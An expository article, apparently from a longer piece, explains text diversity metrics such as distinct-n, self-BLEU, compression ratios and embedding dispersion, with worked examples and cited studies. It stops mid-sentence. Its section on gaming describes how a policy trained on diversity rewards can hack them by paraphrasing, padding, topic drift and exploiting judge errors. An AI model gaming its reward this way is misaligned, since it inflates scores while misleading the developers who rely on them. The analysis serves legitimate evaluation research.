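# Text diversity metrics and how optimizers game them

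## What a text diversity metric is meant to measure

A text diversity metric measures how much the texts in a collection vary and gives the result as a single number. Researchers use such metrics to compare language models, to check whether a training corpus covers enough ground, and to build rewards that a model learns to maximize. To measure a language model's diversity, they usually score a response set, which is several texts produced for the same prompt. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, define a metric as a function of one such set and score a model by averaging that function over many prompts.

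The field has no agreed metric. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, found 188 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 that quantified diversity. Those papers used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes the same name referred to two different computations. Few justified their choice of measure. Before picking a formula, a researcher has to decide which texts to compare, whether to count differences in wording or only in message, and how to treat bad text.

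### One response set or a whole corpus

Suppose a model has one fixed, suitable reply for each question. Its answers to any single question never vary, but its answers to a thousand different questions vary widely. If a model instead picks at random from the same ten stock phrases whatever the question, its answers to each question vary a lot, but the response sets for all thousand questions look alike.

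Researchers therefore separate per-input diversity (among responses to one prompt) from across-input diversity (among responses to different prompts). A model can score higher on one and lower on the other. *ORPO* (2024) introduced a method for tuning models on human preferences and compared it with an older method, direct preference optimization (DPO). It measured how similar responses were using embeddings, which are vectors that a trained encoder assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. Models tuned with ORPO gave more similar responses to the same prompt than models tuned with DPO. Across prompts, however, the small model Phi-2 gave less similar responses after ORPO than after DPO, perhaps because its answers followed each instruction more closely. A gain in across-input diversity is therefore not evidence that a user who asks the same question twice will get two different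 answers.

The diversity of a whole corpus can be divided into three components, following a framework that Stirling published in 2007. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Estève and colleagues illustrate balance and disparity with animals. Three species with 100 specimens each are more balanced than three species with 150, 100 and 50, and five bird species plus five insect species are more disparate than ten insect species. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests metrics on collections of 10,000 items, varying each component separately.

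Balance can vary little in a small set of responses, since three responses can only be all alike, two alike and one different, or all different. Disparity still matters, because plans to swim, run and cycle are more alike than plans to swim, shop and stay home, even though each set contains three different plans.

### Form and content

Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, with content as different as possible (set A). Each worker then chose one of those replies and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning (set B). For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", set A includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while set B includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but every reply in set B has the same meaning.

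Set B has form diversity, which is variety in syntax, vocabulary and register. Set A has both form diversity and content diversity, which is variety in what the replies say, including their sentiment and relevance.

Form diversity and content diversity are not independent. Tevet and Berant observe that people can easily vary the form while keeping the content the same, but can hardly vary the content without changing the words. Very low form diversity is therefore good evidence of low content diversity, but high form diversity is weak evidence about content. In their data, a metric based on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) largely failed to separate sets like A from sets like B.

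Two diversity metrics can move in opposite directions on the outputs of current models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. On a story-writing task, a count of distinct n-grams, adjusted for the number expected by chance, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model. Over the same stages, the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone using only one of these metrics would report either a large gain or a large loss in diversity, depending on which one they chose.

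### Four sets of answers to one question

We can work through the metrics by hand with a smaller example. The prompt is "What are your plans for Saturday?", and each set has three responses.

| Set | Responses | Different plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R (repeats) | "I will go swimming"; "I will go swimming"; "I will go swimming" | 1 |
| P (paraphrases) | "I will go swimming"; "Heading to the pool"; "Doing some laps today" | 1 |
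| C (different content) | "I will go swimming"; "I will go shopping"; "I will stay home" | 3 |
| N (noise) | "I will go swimming florp"; "I will go swimming zindle"; "I will go swimming quabbit" | 1 |

Every response in R, P and C has four words, so length cannot explain a difference between their scores. The responses in P share no words but all give the same plan. C repeats "I will" three times, with a different plan each time. A sound content metric should score C well above the other three sets. A form metric may rightly score P highest, because its wording varies most.

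The counts in the column of plans depend on the grain, meaning how finely we distinguish one plan from another. Someone heading to the pool may only want to sunbathe, so at a finer grain P contains two plans. If we care only whether the speaker will leave the house, C contains two plans, not three. Every content metric has some grain built into it, usually through the data used to train its encoder or classifier, and that grain may not match the one the user has in mind.

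### Whether quality counts

Set N raises a further question. Its responses do differ from one another, but nobody wants the difference. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that random tokens would be as diverse as text can get and of no use to anyone. They propose to count only good responses, and they define effective semantic diversity as

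$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid responses}}{\text{number of all responses}}$$

Set C scores 3/3, and sets R and P each score 1/3. Set N scores 1/3 if the quality check allows a stray word and 0 otherwise.

Whether a metric accounts for quality can change which models appear more diverse. Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled several programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without error and returned a result, and treated two programs as having the same meaning if their outputs matched on all the inputs. Models tuned on human preferences often scored lower than models without that tuning on metrics that ignore quality, but higher on effective semantic diversity, which accounts for both validity and meaning. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but they produced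 enough additional valid programs to score higher overall.

When a diversity score includes quality, a model that makes fewer errors will score higher even if it has no new ideas. Tevet and Berant tried to keep quality out. Their pilot raters gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poor, so in the main study workers first rated the quality of one response and were then told to ignore quality when they rated diversity. A combined score is probably more useful for choosing a model to deploy, but it is safer to report quality and diversity separately when testing whether a training method added variety.

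More diversity is not always better. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which presents a method for training models to give varied answers, uses Albert Einstein's birthday as an example of a question with a single correct answer. A response set for that prompt should look like R.

### How a score becomes a training signal

People reward diversity because post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, narrows what a model produces. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished versions of Olmo 3. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for one website that sells leather wallets, and all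 four sampled responses are "Amazon".

The developers wanted some of this narrowing, because wrong answers also add variety and training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of diversity remained among correct responses alone. About 83% of it remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

The usual remedy adds a diversity reward during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. The model in training is the policy. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy sample a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage for each:

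$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Responses above the group average have a positive advantage, and the update makes them more likely. Responses below the average become less likely.

A metric that scores the whole set can't be used directly in this scheme, because every response would get the same bonus, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Each response needs its own score. Li and colleagues use the fraction of the other responses that a trained classifier labels as different from it in meaning. For example, suppose the group is "I will go swimming", "Heading to the pool" and "I will stay home". If the classifier treats the first two as equivalent, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. The update favours "I will stay home", which is 1/3 above the mean, over the two swimming answers, which are 1/6 below it. Diversity has no effect on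 the update for set R, where every score is 0 and there is no more distinct response to reinforce, or for set C, where every score is 1 and there is no repetition to correct.

A second term in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. This KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) enters with a weight $\beta$:

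$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains the narrowing using the known form of the best possible policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so a slight difference in reward is enough to remove an almost equally good answer from the response set.

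By the same arithmetic, the KL penalty gives limited protection against nonsense. Suppose "I will go swimming florp" is a million times less likely than the plain sentence under the starting model. At $\beta = 0.01$, the two become equally likely once the odd sentence's reward is 0.14 higher. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a fixed reward for each response, while a diversity reward depends on the rest of the group, and real training stops short of the optimum. Some recipes drop the penalty altogether. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 uses a variant of GRPO without it.

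### Gaming and its four forms

Gaming means raising the score without raising the kind of variety the score should represent. It is closely related to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a policy that maximizes a measured reward while the developers' real objective suffers, and traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gaming is somewhat broader here because it doesn't require anything to get worse. A policy that moves from R to P does no harm, but it is rewarded for content diversity it has not produced.

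What counts as gaming therefore depends on what the texts are for. P would be useful to a developer who needs many phrasings of one request, for example to train a voice assistant, but useless to someone who wanted ideas for the weekend.

The temptation (if a word from human conduct will do for an optimizer) is strongest on hard tasks, where a reward for varied text is much easier to get than a reward for correct text, as *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes. Gaming takes four main forms:

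- Paraphrase: the policy rewords a single message, as in P.
- Token noise or padding: the policy inserts random words, as in N, or adds text that the task did not ask for after or around an adequate answer, a habit that *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) documents on school mathematics problems.
- Topic drift: the policy gains distance from its other responses by leaving the subject, for instance by answering the question about Saturday with a fact about volcanoes.
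- Judge exploitation: where a judge (a language model or classifier) rates the texts or decides whether two of them mean the same, the policy finds texts on which the judge errs.

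## Counting repeated words and phrases: distinct-n, self-BLEU and compression ratios

The simplest diversity metrics count how often the same words, phrases or strings of characters recur in a set of texts. They measure form diversity, not content diversity. They need no trained encoder or judge, and researchers still use them widely. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, samples ten outputs for each prompt and scores them with distinct-n and self-BLEU, among other metrics.

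### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a set that remains after removing duplicates:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice, and a score near 0 means that almost every n-gram is a repeat. Among the answers to "What are your plans for Saturday?", for example, set R ("I will go swimming" three times) has 12 words but only 4 different ones, so distinct-1 is 4/12, or 0.33. Each response has three bigrams (runs of two words), so the set has 9 bigrams but only 3 different ones, and distinct-2 is also 0.33. Set N, which adds a nonsense word after each sentence, has 7 different words among 15 and 6 different bigrams among 12, so its scores are 0.47 and 0.50. Set C, with its three plans, has 7 different words among 12 and 6 different bigrams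 among 9, so its scores are 0.58 and 0.67. The paraphrases in set P share no words, so both scores are 1.00.

Distinct-n comes from work on early neural chatbots, which tended to give the same dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the responses from a standard model trained on film subtitles. They penalized replies that would be likely whatever the other person had said. On Twitter conversations, their best version raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270.

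Those numbers are much lower than the 0.33 of set R, even though set R is nothing but repetition. They are low because Li, Galley and colleagues pooled the replies to about 2,000 different messages and computed one score for the whole pool, and common words such as "I" and "the" recur constantly in a pool of that size. The score also measured diversity across inputs, whereas most people who now use distinct-n on a response set want to measure diversity among responses to one prompt.

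Their results already showed that a higher score need not mean better replies. Two older systems built on machine translation had higher distinct-2 scores (0.351 and 0.358) than the new model, but human judges preferred the new model's replies to those of both. In a footnote, the researchers reported that adding a step to select dissimilar replies increased lexical diversity but not semantic diversity, giving pairs such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

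The original formula, from Li, Galley and colleagues, divides the number of different bigrams by the number of words, not by the number of bigrams as above. This gives set P a distinct-2 of 9/12, or 0.75, and no set of four-word responses can score higher. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) also divides by words, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* divides by n-grams. The difference is large for short answers but almost disappears in long texts. Some papers report the complement instead. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), seq-rep-n is 1 minus the share of different n-grams, so high values mean repetition.

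### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU compares each text with the others in its set. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as part of a platform for comparing text generators. Many of those generators were generative adversarial networks, so the platform needed a score that would detect mode collapse, a common failure in which such a network produces a single sample or a small family of very similar ones.

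They adapted BLEU, a score that Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU measures how much a candidate text overlaps with one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text $s$ in a set $S$ as the candidate, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}\big(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}\big)$$

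BLEU itself has two parts. The n-gram precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram counts as matched at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, so "swimming swimming swimming swimming" would have a precision of only 1/4 against "I will go swimming". BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for all lengths up to some maximum $m$ and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

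$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\cdot \big(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_m\big)^{1/m}$$

Here $c$ is the candidate's length and $r$ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. Without the penalty, a translation system could get perfect precision by producing only the one or two words most likely to appear in a reference.

With $m = 2$, "I will go swimming" in set C shares three of its four words and two of its three bigrams with the other responses, so its BLEU is $\sqrt{3/4 \times 2/3} = 0.71$. "I will go shopping" gets the same score. "I will stay home" shares two of its four words and one of its three bigrams, so it scores $\sqrt{2/4 \times 1/3} = 0.41$. The average for set C is 0.61. In set N, each response shares four of five words and three of four bigrams, so each scores $\sqrt{4/5 \times 3/4} = 0.77$. Every response in set R has an exact copy and scores 1, and the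 responses in set P have no overlap and score 0.

| Set | Different plans | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU ($m=2$; low means diverse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R (repeats) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| N (noise) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| C (different content) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| P (paraphrases) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both metrics rank the paraphrases in P above the different plans in C. P gets a perfect score with a single plan, while C loses points because its responses share the frame "I will". This ranking is backwards for a user who wants varied ideas, and it would get worse if the prompt required a fixed format, since every response would then have to repeat the same words. N also beats R on both metrics because of three nonsense words. This becomes a serious problem once a policy trains against the score.

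The brevity penalty lowers the BLEU score of output that is too short, which discourages short output in translation but rewards it in self-BLEU, where a lower score is better. Suppose we cut one of the three responses in set R down to "I will". All its n-grams still match, but the penalty reduces its BLEU from 1 to $e^{1-4/2} = 0.37$. The self-BLEU of the set falls from 1.00 to 0.79, although the set contains no new words.

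### Why longer texts score lower

Li, Galley and colleagues divided by the number of words so that the metric would not favour long responses, but this overcorrects. A text of 2,000 words doesn't contain twice as many different words as a text of 1,000, because writers reuse words. The number of different words in a corpus grows roughly as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.7, doubling the amount of text would lower distinct-1 by 19% even if the author wrote in the same way.

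*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists had met this problem long before, when they used the same ratio to assess the speech of children with communication disorders and found that it fell as a child said more. To isolate the effect, Liu and colleagues drew words from a fixed artificial distribution and formed sets of 2,000 sentences of various lengths. Distinct-1 dropped sharply as the sentences grew longer, and film subtitles showed the same pattern. A developer could therefore improve a model's distinct-n by adjusting a decoding setting to make its responses shorter.

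Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words we would expect in a text of that length. Suppose we draw $T$ words independently from a vocabulary of $V$ words, each equally likely. A single draw misses a given word with probability $(V-1)/V$, and all $T$ draws miss it with probability $((V-1)/V)^T$. The word therefore appears at least once with probability $1 - ((V-1)/V)^T$, and adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives the expected number of different words. If the text actually contains $D$ different words, then

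$$\text{EAD} = \frac{D}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Real words are far from equally likely. Liu and colleagues would have preferred to use the true distribution, but there is no efficient way to compute the chance that each word never appears in a set of responses. They use equal probabilities as an upper bound and assume that the expected number of distinct words in real text grows with length in about the same proportion. They recommend using the same vocabulary size for all comparisons, such as the 30,522 of the language model BERT. With that value, the EAD denominator grows from about 19,100 for a pool of 30,000 words to about 30,300 for a pool of 150,000, a factor of 1.6, while the distinct-1 denominator grows by a factor of 5.

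To test the correction, they took the outputs of ten dialogue methods on two datasets, DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles. For each method, crowd workers rated the diversity of 100 groups of 15 responses. The table shows how each metric correlates with these ratings across the ten methods.

| Coefficient | DailyDialog: distinct-1 | DailyDialog: EAD | OpenSubtitles: distinct-1 | OpenSubtitles: EAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
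| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD is ahead in every row, and two methods tested on DailyDialog show why. Both had a distinct-1 score of 2.35 (on the paper's scale), but one's responses averaged 9.93 words and the other's 8.67. The method with longer responses had the higher EAD score, 5.23 to 4.80, and the higher human rating, 5.35 to 5.08.

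This is modest support, though. With only ten methods, the difference between 0.56 and 0.60 could easily be chance. The instructions also told raters not to count different words, because new words are harder to add as a sentence gets longer, and asked whether each sentence was diverse for its length. Raters who follow these instructions will tend to agree with a metric that allows for length. EAD matched this length-adjusted notion of lexical diversity slightly better than distinct-1 did, but the study doesn't show whether people would allow for length without being told to.

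EAD is also almost identical to distinct-n on small response sets, so it still depends on length. Three responses of 200 words each contain 600 words, and the formula expects about 594 different ones. The correction is 1%, while words like "the" and "of" cause far more repetition than that in 600 words of real text. For longer n-grams the correction almost disappears. *Beyond Surface Alignment* sets $V$ to the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$, which gives over 900 million possible bigrams with BERT's vocabulary. Even with a million bigrams in the responses, the correction would change the score by only about 0.05%.

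The adjustment can fail in large pools for another reason. On Twitter data, EAD still fell as texts became longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the post length limit makes people say more in fewer words, and they advise plotting EAD against length on the training data before relying on the metric.

Another remedy is to compare each response only with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) sorts a large collection of responses by length, divides the diversity scores at each length into ten equal groups, and records which group a new response falls into. A long story then has to be more varied than other long stories to score well. The method works with any diversity metric, but the result depends on which responses are in the collection.

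### Compression ratios

A file compressor shortens a text by removing repetition, so how much a text shrinks measures how repetitive it is. Researchers usually use gzip, a standard program that reads the text from left to right and replaces each string that has already occurred with a pointer. The pointer gives how far back to go and how many characters to copy.

To compress the text "I will go swimming. I will go shopping.", gzip writes out the first 20 characters (including the space after the full stop) because it has nothing to copy. The second sentence begins with "I will go s", which has already occurred, so gzip writes a pointer that goes back 20 characters and copies 11. It then writes out "hopp" and uses another pointer for "ing.", going back 20 characters again and copying 4. It has written out 24 of the 39 characters. Finally, gzip gives shorter codes to the symbols that occur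 most often.

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts in a collection into one file and compute

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}$$

A high ratio means the text is repetitive. The example sets are too small for a meaningful ratio, because gzip adds about 18 bytes of overhead to every file, which is nearly a third of the size of set R. But we can do the copying step by hand. We join the responses in each set with a full stop and a space, and allow pointers for strings of at least three characters.

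| Set | Characters | Copied by pointers | Written out | Share written out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R (repeats) | 59 | 39 | 20 | 34% |
| N (noise) | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| C (different content) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 60% |
| P (paraphrases) | 63 | 10 | 53 | 84% |

The order is the same as before, with the paraphrases on top. In P, gzip can copy only short strings such as "ing", and it can't detect that "swimming" and "laps" are related. Compression is faster than distinct-n and doesn't require choosing $n$, since a pointer can copy a word ending, a phrase or a whole paragraph.

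Papers differ on how to calculate the compression ratio. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) and *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) both divide the compressed size by the original size, so high values mean little repetition. Shaib and colleagues describe the ratio the same way in their prose, but their formula and results use the original size divided by the compressed size. In *Ontological Instability*, human text had a ratio of 0.541 and machine text 0.587, so the machine text was less repetitive. A reader used to the other convention might conclude the opposite. Under that convention, the ratios would be about 1.85 for human text and 1.70 for machine text.

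The result also depends on whether the researcher compresses each text separately or all of them together. Both 2026 papers compress each document separately, which measures repetition within a document. Set R would look as diverse as any other set under that procedure, because a single "I will go swimming" contains no repeated text. Measuring the diversity of a response set or a corpus requires compressing all the texts in one file, where the repetition across set R's three identical responses can be detected.

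A variant of the metric detects repeated sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues replace each word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and compress the resulting sequence. In 500 news summaries by the model Flan-T5, they found 37 instances of one pattern, including "Christopher Barry, a 53-year-old man, was" and "Charles Collins, a 28-year-old man, saved". These phrases share few words, so counting repeated words would mostly miss the pattern.

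### How the metrics compare on the same texts

Shaib and colleagues studied which of these scores are worth reporting. They took 500 articles from each of two English news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, and had six models summarize them: Llama-2, GPT-4, Flan-T5, StableLM, Mistral and StableBeluga. For comparison, they also scored three kinds of human text: the articles, the first three sentences of each article, and summaries by journalists. Each score covers 500 texts, one per article, so the study measures across-input diversity.

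Besides the metrics above, they included self-repetition, which Salkar and colleagues introduced in 2022 to detect long phrases that recur across a model's outputs. For a text $d$ with $k$ four-word sequences, let $N_i$ be the number of other texts in which sequence $i$ appears. Then

$$\text{SRS}(d) = \log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} N_i + 1\Big)$$

and the self-repetition of the collection is the average over its texts. In set R, the one four-word sequence in each response appears in both of the others, so the score is $\log 3$, or 1.10. Set N also scores 1.10, because the nonsense words add new sequences without removing the old one. C and P both score 0. Of the metrics in this section, self-repetition is the only one that gives N no credit over R, but it can't tell different plans from paraphrases either.

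Compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the other scores on the news data. Shaib and colleagues conclude that it captures the information in all the scores based on counting different words or n-grams, including a sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, and that it is much faster to compute than self-BLEU. A researcher who reports compression ratio, distinct-1 and distinct-2 therefore has little more evidence of a gain than any one of them would provide.

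Length affected nearly everything. The correlations between each score and the number of words on CNN/DailyMail were:

| Score | Correlation with length |
| --- | --- |
| Self-repetition | 0.904 |
| Compression ratio | 0.867 |
| Compression ratio, parts of speech | 0.832 |
| Sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 | 0.810 |
| Moving-average share of different words | 0.790 |
| Average similarity by BERTScore | 0.579 |
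| Self-BLEU | 0.235 |

BERTScore compares texts using embeddings of their words. The moving average slides a fixed-size window along the text and averages the share of different words in each window. Its inventors designed it to be insensitive to length, so its correlation of 0.79 with length is surprising. This may be partly because the longest model summaries really were the most formulaic. A correlation over so few sources of text can't separate the effect of length from that of formulaic writing.

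Self-BLEU's low correlation with length in this table is weak evidence that length doesn't affect it, because most of the scores are near zero and have little room to vary. On CNN/DailyMail, self-BLEU was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources, and only Mistral (0.036) and StableBeluga (0.047) stood out. The scores are low because summaries of different articles share few long phrases. Responses to a single prompt overlap much more, so self-BLEU might depend more strongly on length there.

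Raw compression ratios can mislead when texts differ in length, as the human texts in XSUM show. A higher ratio indicates more repetition. The full articles, which averaged 310 words, had a ratio of 2.511, compared with 2.316 for their first three sentences and 2.276 for the 21-word reference summaries. When Shaib and colleagues cut all texts to the length of the shortest, the order reversed, with ratios of 2.162 for the articles, 2.179 for the opening sentences and 2.230 for the summaries.

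Cutting texts short discards any repetition near the end. In the same XSUM comparison, it lowered the self-BLEU of Mistral and StableBeluga from 0.044 and 0.046 to 0, removing the feature that had set these two models apart.

A comparison needs no correction for length if the shorter texts are also the more repetitive ones, because greater length makes texts score as more repetitive. Flan-T5 wrote the shortest XSUM summaries, at 21 words, but had a compression ratio of 2.666, higher than every other source except StableLM, which wrote 109 words. After the cut, Flan-T5 had the highest ratio of all. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama-2 scored as less diverse than Mistral on seven of the metrics, although its summaries were somewhat shorter. A finding that the longer texts are more repetitive supports no conclusion until someone has controlled for length.

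Comparing texts of similar length also avoids the problem. Shaib and colleagues rescored an earlier experiment in which people wrote either alone or with the help of one of two language models. The average text had between 370 and 375 words in all three conditions, and people who wrote alone produced the most diverse texts by every score.

Length can also change which training corpus looks most diverse. Among five collections of instructions for training models, Open Assistant ranked third by compression ratio, at 2.886, behind Dolly at 2.578. Open Assistant's instructions average 78 words, compared with 12 for Dolly's. When Shaib and colleagues reduced the collections to the same number of instructions and the same length, Open Assistant ranked first at 2.370 and Dolly fell to third at 2.832. Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote with almost no human labour, ranked last both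 times, at 4.191 and 6.036.

They recommend reporting four scores together: compression ratio, self-repetition of long n-grams, self-BLEU, and average similarity by BERTScore. They reason that these four correlate only weakly with one another, so each adds information the others lack. Low correlation alone doesn't make a metric informative, however, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the other scores. BERTScore is the weakest of the four in their own results. It detected no difference between human and model text on either dataset, and they describe it as perhaps not useful for that purpose. The part-of-speech compression ratio detected the most differences. The study has no human ratings of diversity, so it shows which scores are redundant but not which ones match what readers notice.

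### Settings that change the result

Two papers can report different values of the same metric for the same texts, because each metric involves choices that authors often don't state.

Tokenization, the way a program splits text into units, is the most basic of them. Suppose the responses in set R were "I will go swimming", "I will go swimming." and "I will go swimming!". A program that splits only at spaces treats the last words as three different words and gives a distinct-1 of 6/12, or 0.50. If it counts punctuation marks as separate units, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. If it removes them, the score is 0.33 again. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computes self-BLEU without splitting the text into words, because responses sampled with high randomness contained non-word strings with no spaces between them. This is reasonable for such text, but the scores aren't comparable with word-level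 ones. If the units are single characters, for instance, even the paraphrases in set P overlap, since all three contain "ing".

The maximum n-gram length matters most for self-BLEU. For set C, self-BLEU is 0.61 with n-grams up to length 2, 0.42 with length 3, and 0 with length 4, where C ties with P. Zhu and colleagues' image-caption benchmark shows the same sensitivity. The network LeakGAN scored 0.966 and a plain language model 0.916 with n-grams up to length 2, but they scored 0.780 and 0.408 with length 5. The choice of length can also reverse a ranking. LeakGAN was less diverse than another network, TextGAN, at lengths 2, 4 and 5 but more diverse at length 3.

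Set C has a self-BLEU of 0 at length 4 because the metric multiplies the precisions together, and the four-word precision is zero. Each response has only one four-word sequence, and none of these match. Smoothing avoids the zero score by adding a small amount to the counts. One common rule adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the single-word one. At length 4, this raises self-BLEU from 0 to 0.59 for set C and from 0.67 to 0.75 for set N. On short responses, smoothing can therefore change self-BLEU by more than the difference between two models.

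Larger sets look less diverse under both metrics. Ten copies of "I will go swimming" have a distinct-1 of 0.10, compared with 0.33 for three copies, though the model behind them is the same. In self-BLEU, each added text is another reference that the others can match. Adding "I will stay in" to set C raises the BLEU of "I will stay home" from 0.41 to 0.71. Published work uses very different set sizes. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) scores sets of 5 texts. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) compares each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999, after finding the Texygen paper unclear about how many it used. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses 10,000 texts. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the set size, which is why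 *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) scored only 1,000 of its 5,000 texts, each against the 4,999 others.

Implementations of self-BLEU also differ in which texts serve as references. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning* averages BLEU over all pairs of texts instead of comparing each text with all the others at once. On set C, this lowers the score from 0.61 to 0.51. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* reports finding no standard implementation and very large differences between the versions in use. It also reports that the original code may include each text among its own references, a mistake that would give every set a score of 1 because a text always matches itself perfectly.

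*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) describes another fault in the official code. The program stored the references at the first evaluation and never updated them, so later evaluations compared a model's new outputs with its old ones. A model whose outputs had changed since the first evaluation would seem diverse even if all its new outputs were identical. Because of these faults, comparing self-BLEU scores across papers is unreliable without checking the code, and it is safer to recompute every system's score with one program.

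The order of the texts in a file affects its compression ratio. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that gzip can only refer back 32 kilobytes. At about six bytes per English word, that is some 5,500 words. In the news data of Shaib and colleagues, this window holds roughly the last hundred of GPT-4's summaries but only the last dozen full articles. Gzip can't remove a repeated phrase if its previous occurrence is further back than that.

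Suppose a file contains ten 100-word responses to each of 1,000 prompts. If we sort it by prompt, the ten responses to a prompt lie within 6 kilobytes and gzip can copy freely among them. If we instead list the first response to every prompt, then the second to every prompt, and so on, successive responses to the same prompt lie about 600 kilobytes apart. The ratio will then not reflect most of the repetition among responses to the same prompt, even though the texts are the same.

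A compressor with a longer memory would reduce this problem. The choice of compressor seems to matter less when the texts are short. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* compared gzip with three alternatives on raw model responses, using a distance based on how much two texts shrink when compressed together. Across 120 pairs of models, the ranking from gzip correlated at 0.958 with the ranking from PPMd, a stronger but slower compressor.

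## Measuring spread with text embeddings

Metrics that count n-grams rank the paraphrases in set P as more diverse than the three plans in set C. Researchers use embeddings to reverse that order, because a good encoder places texts with similar meanings close together even if they share no words. Embedding dispersion is any measure of how far apart the embeddings of a response set are. The result depends on the formula that turns the distances into a score and on whether those distances reflect the differences the user cares about.

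### From a response to a vector

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a fixed number of coordinates. It splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding tokens, and combines these vectors into one, usually by averaging. The popular encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 coordinates. Its developers trained it on pairs of related sentences, adjusting the network to place paired sentences closer to each other than to sentences from other pairs.

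Most metrics then compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

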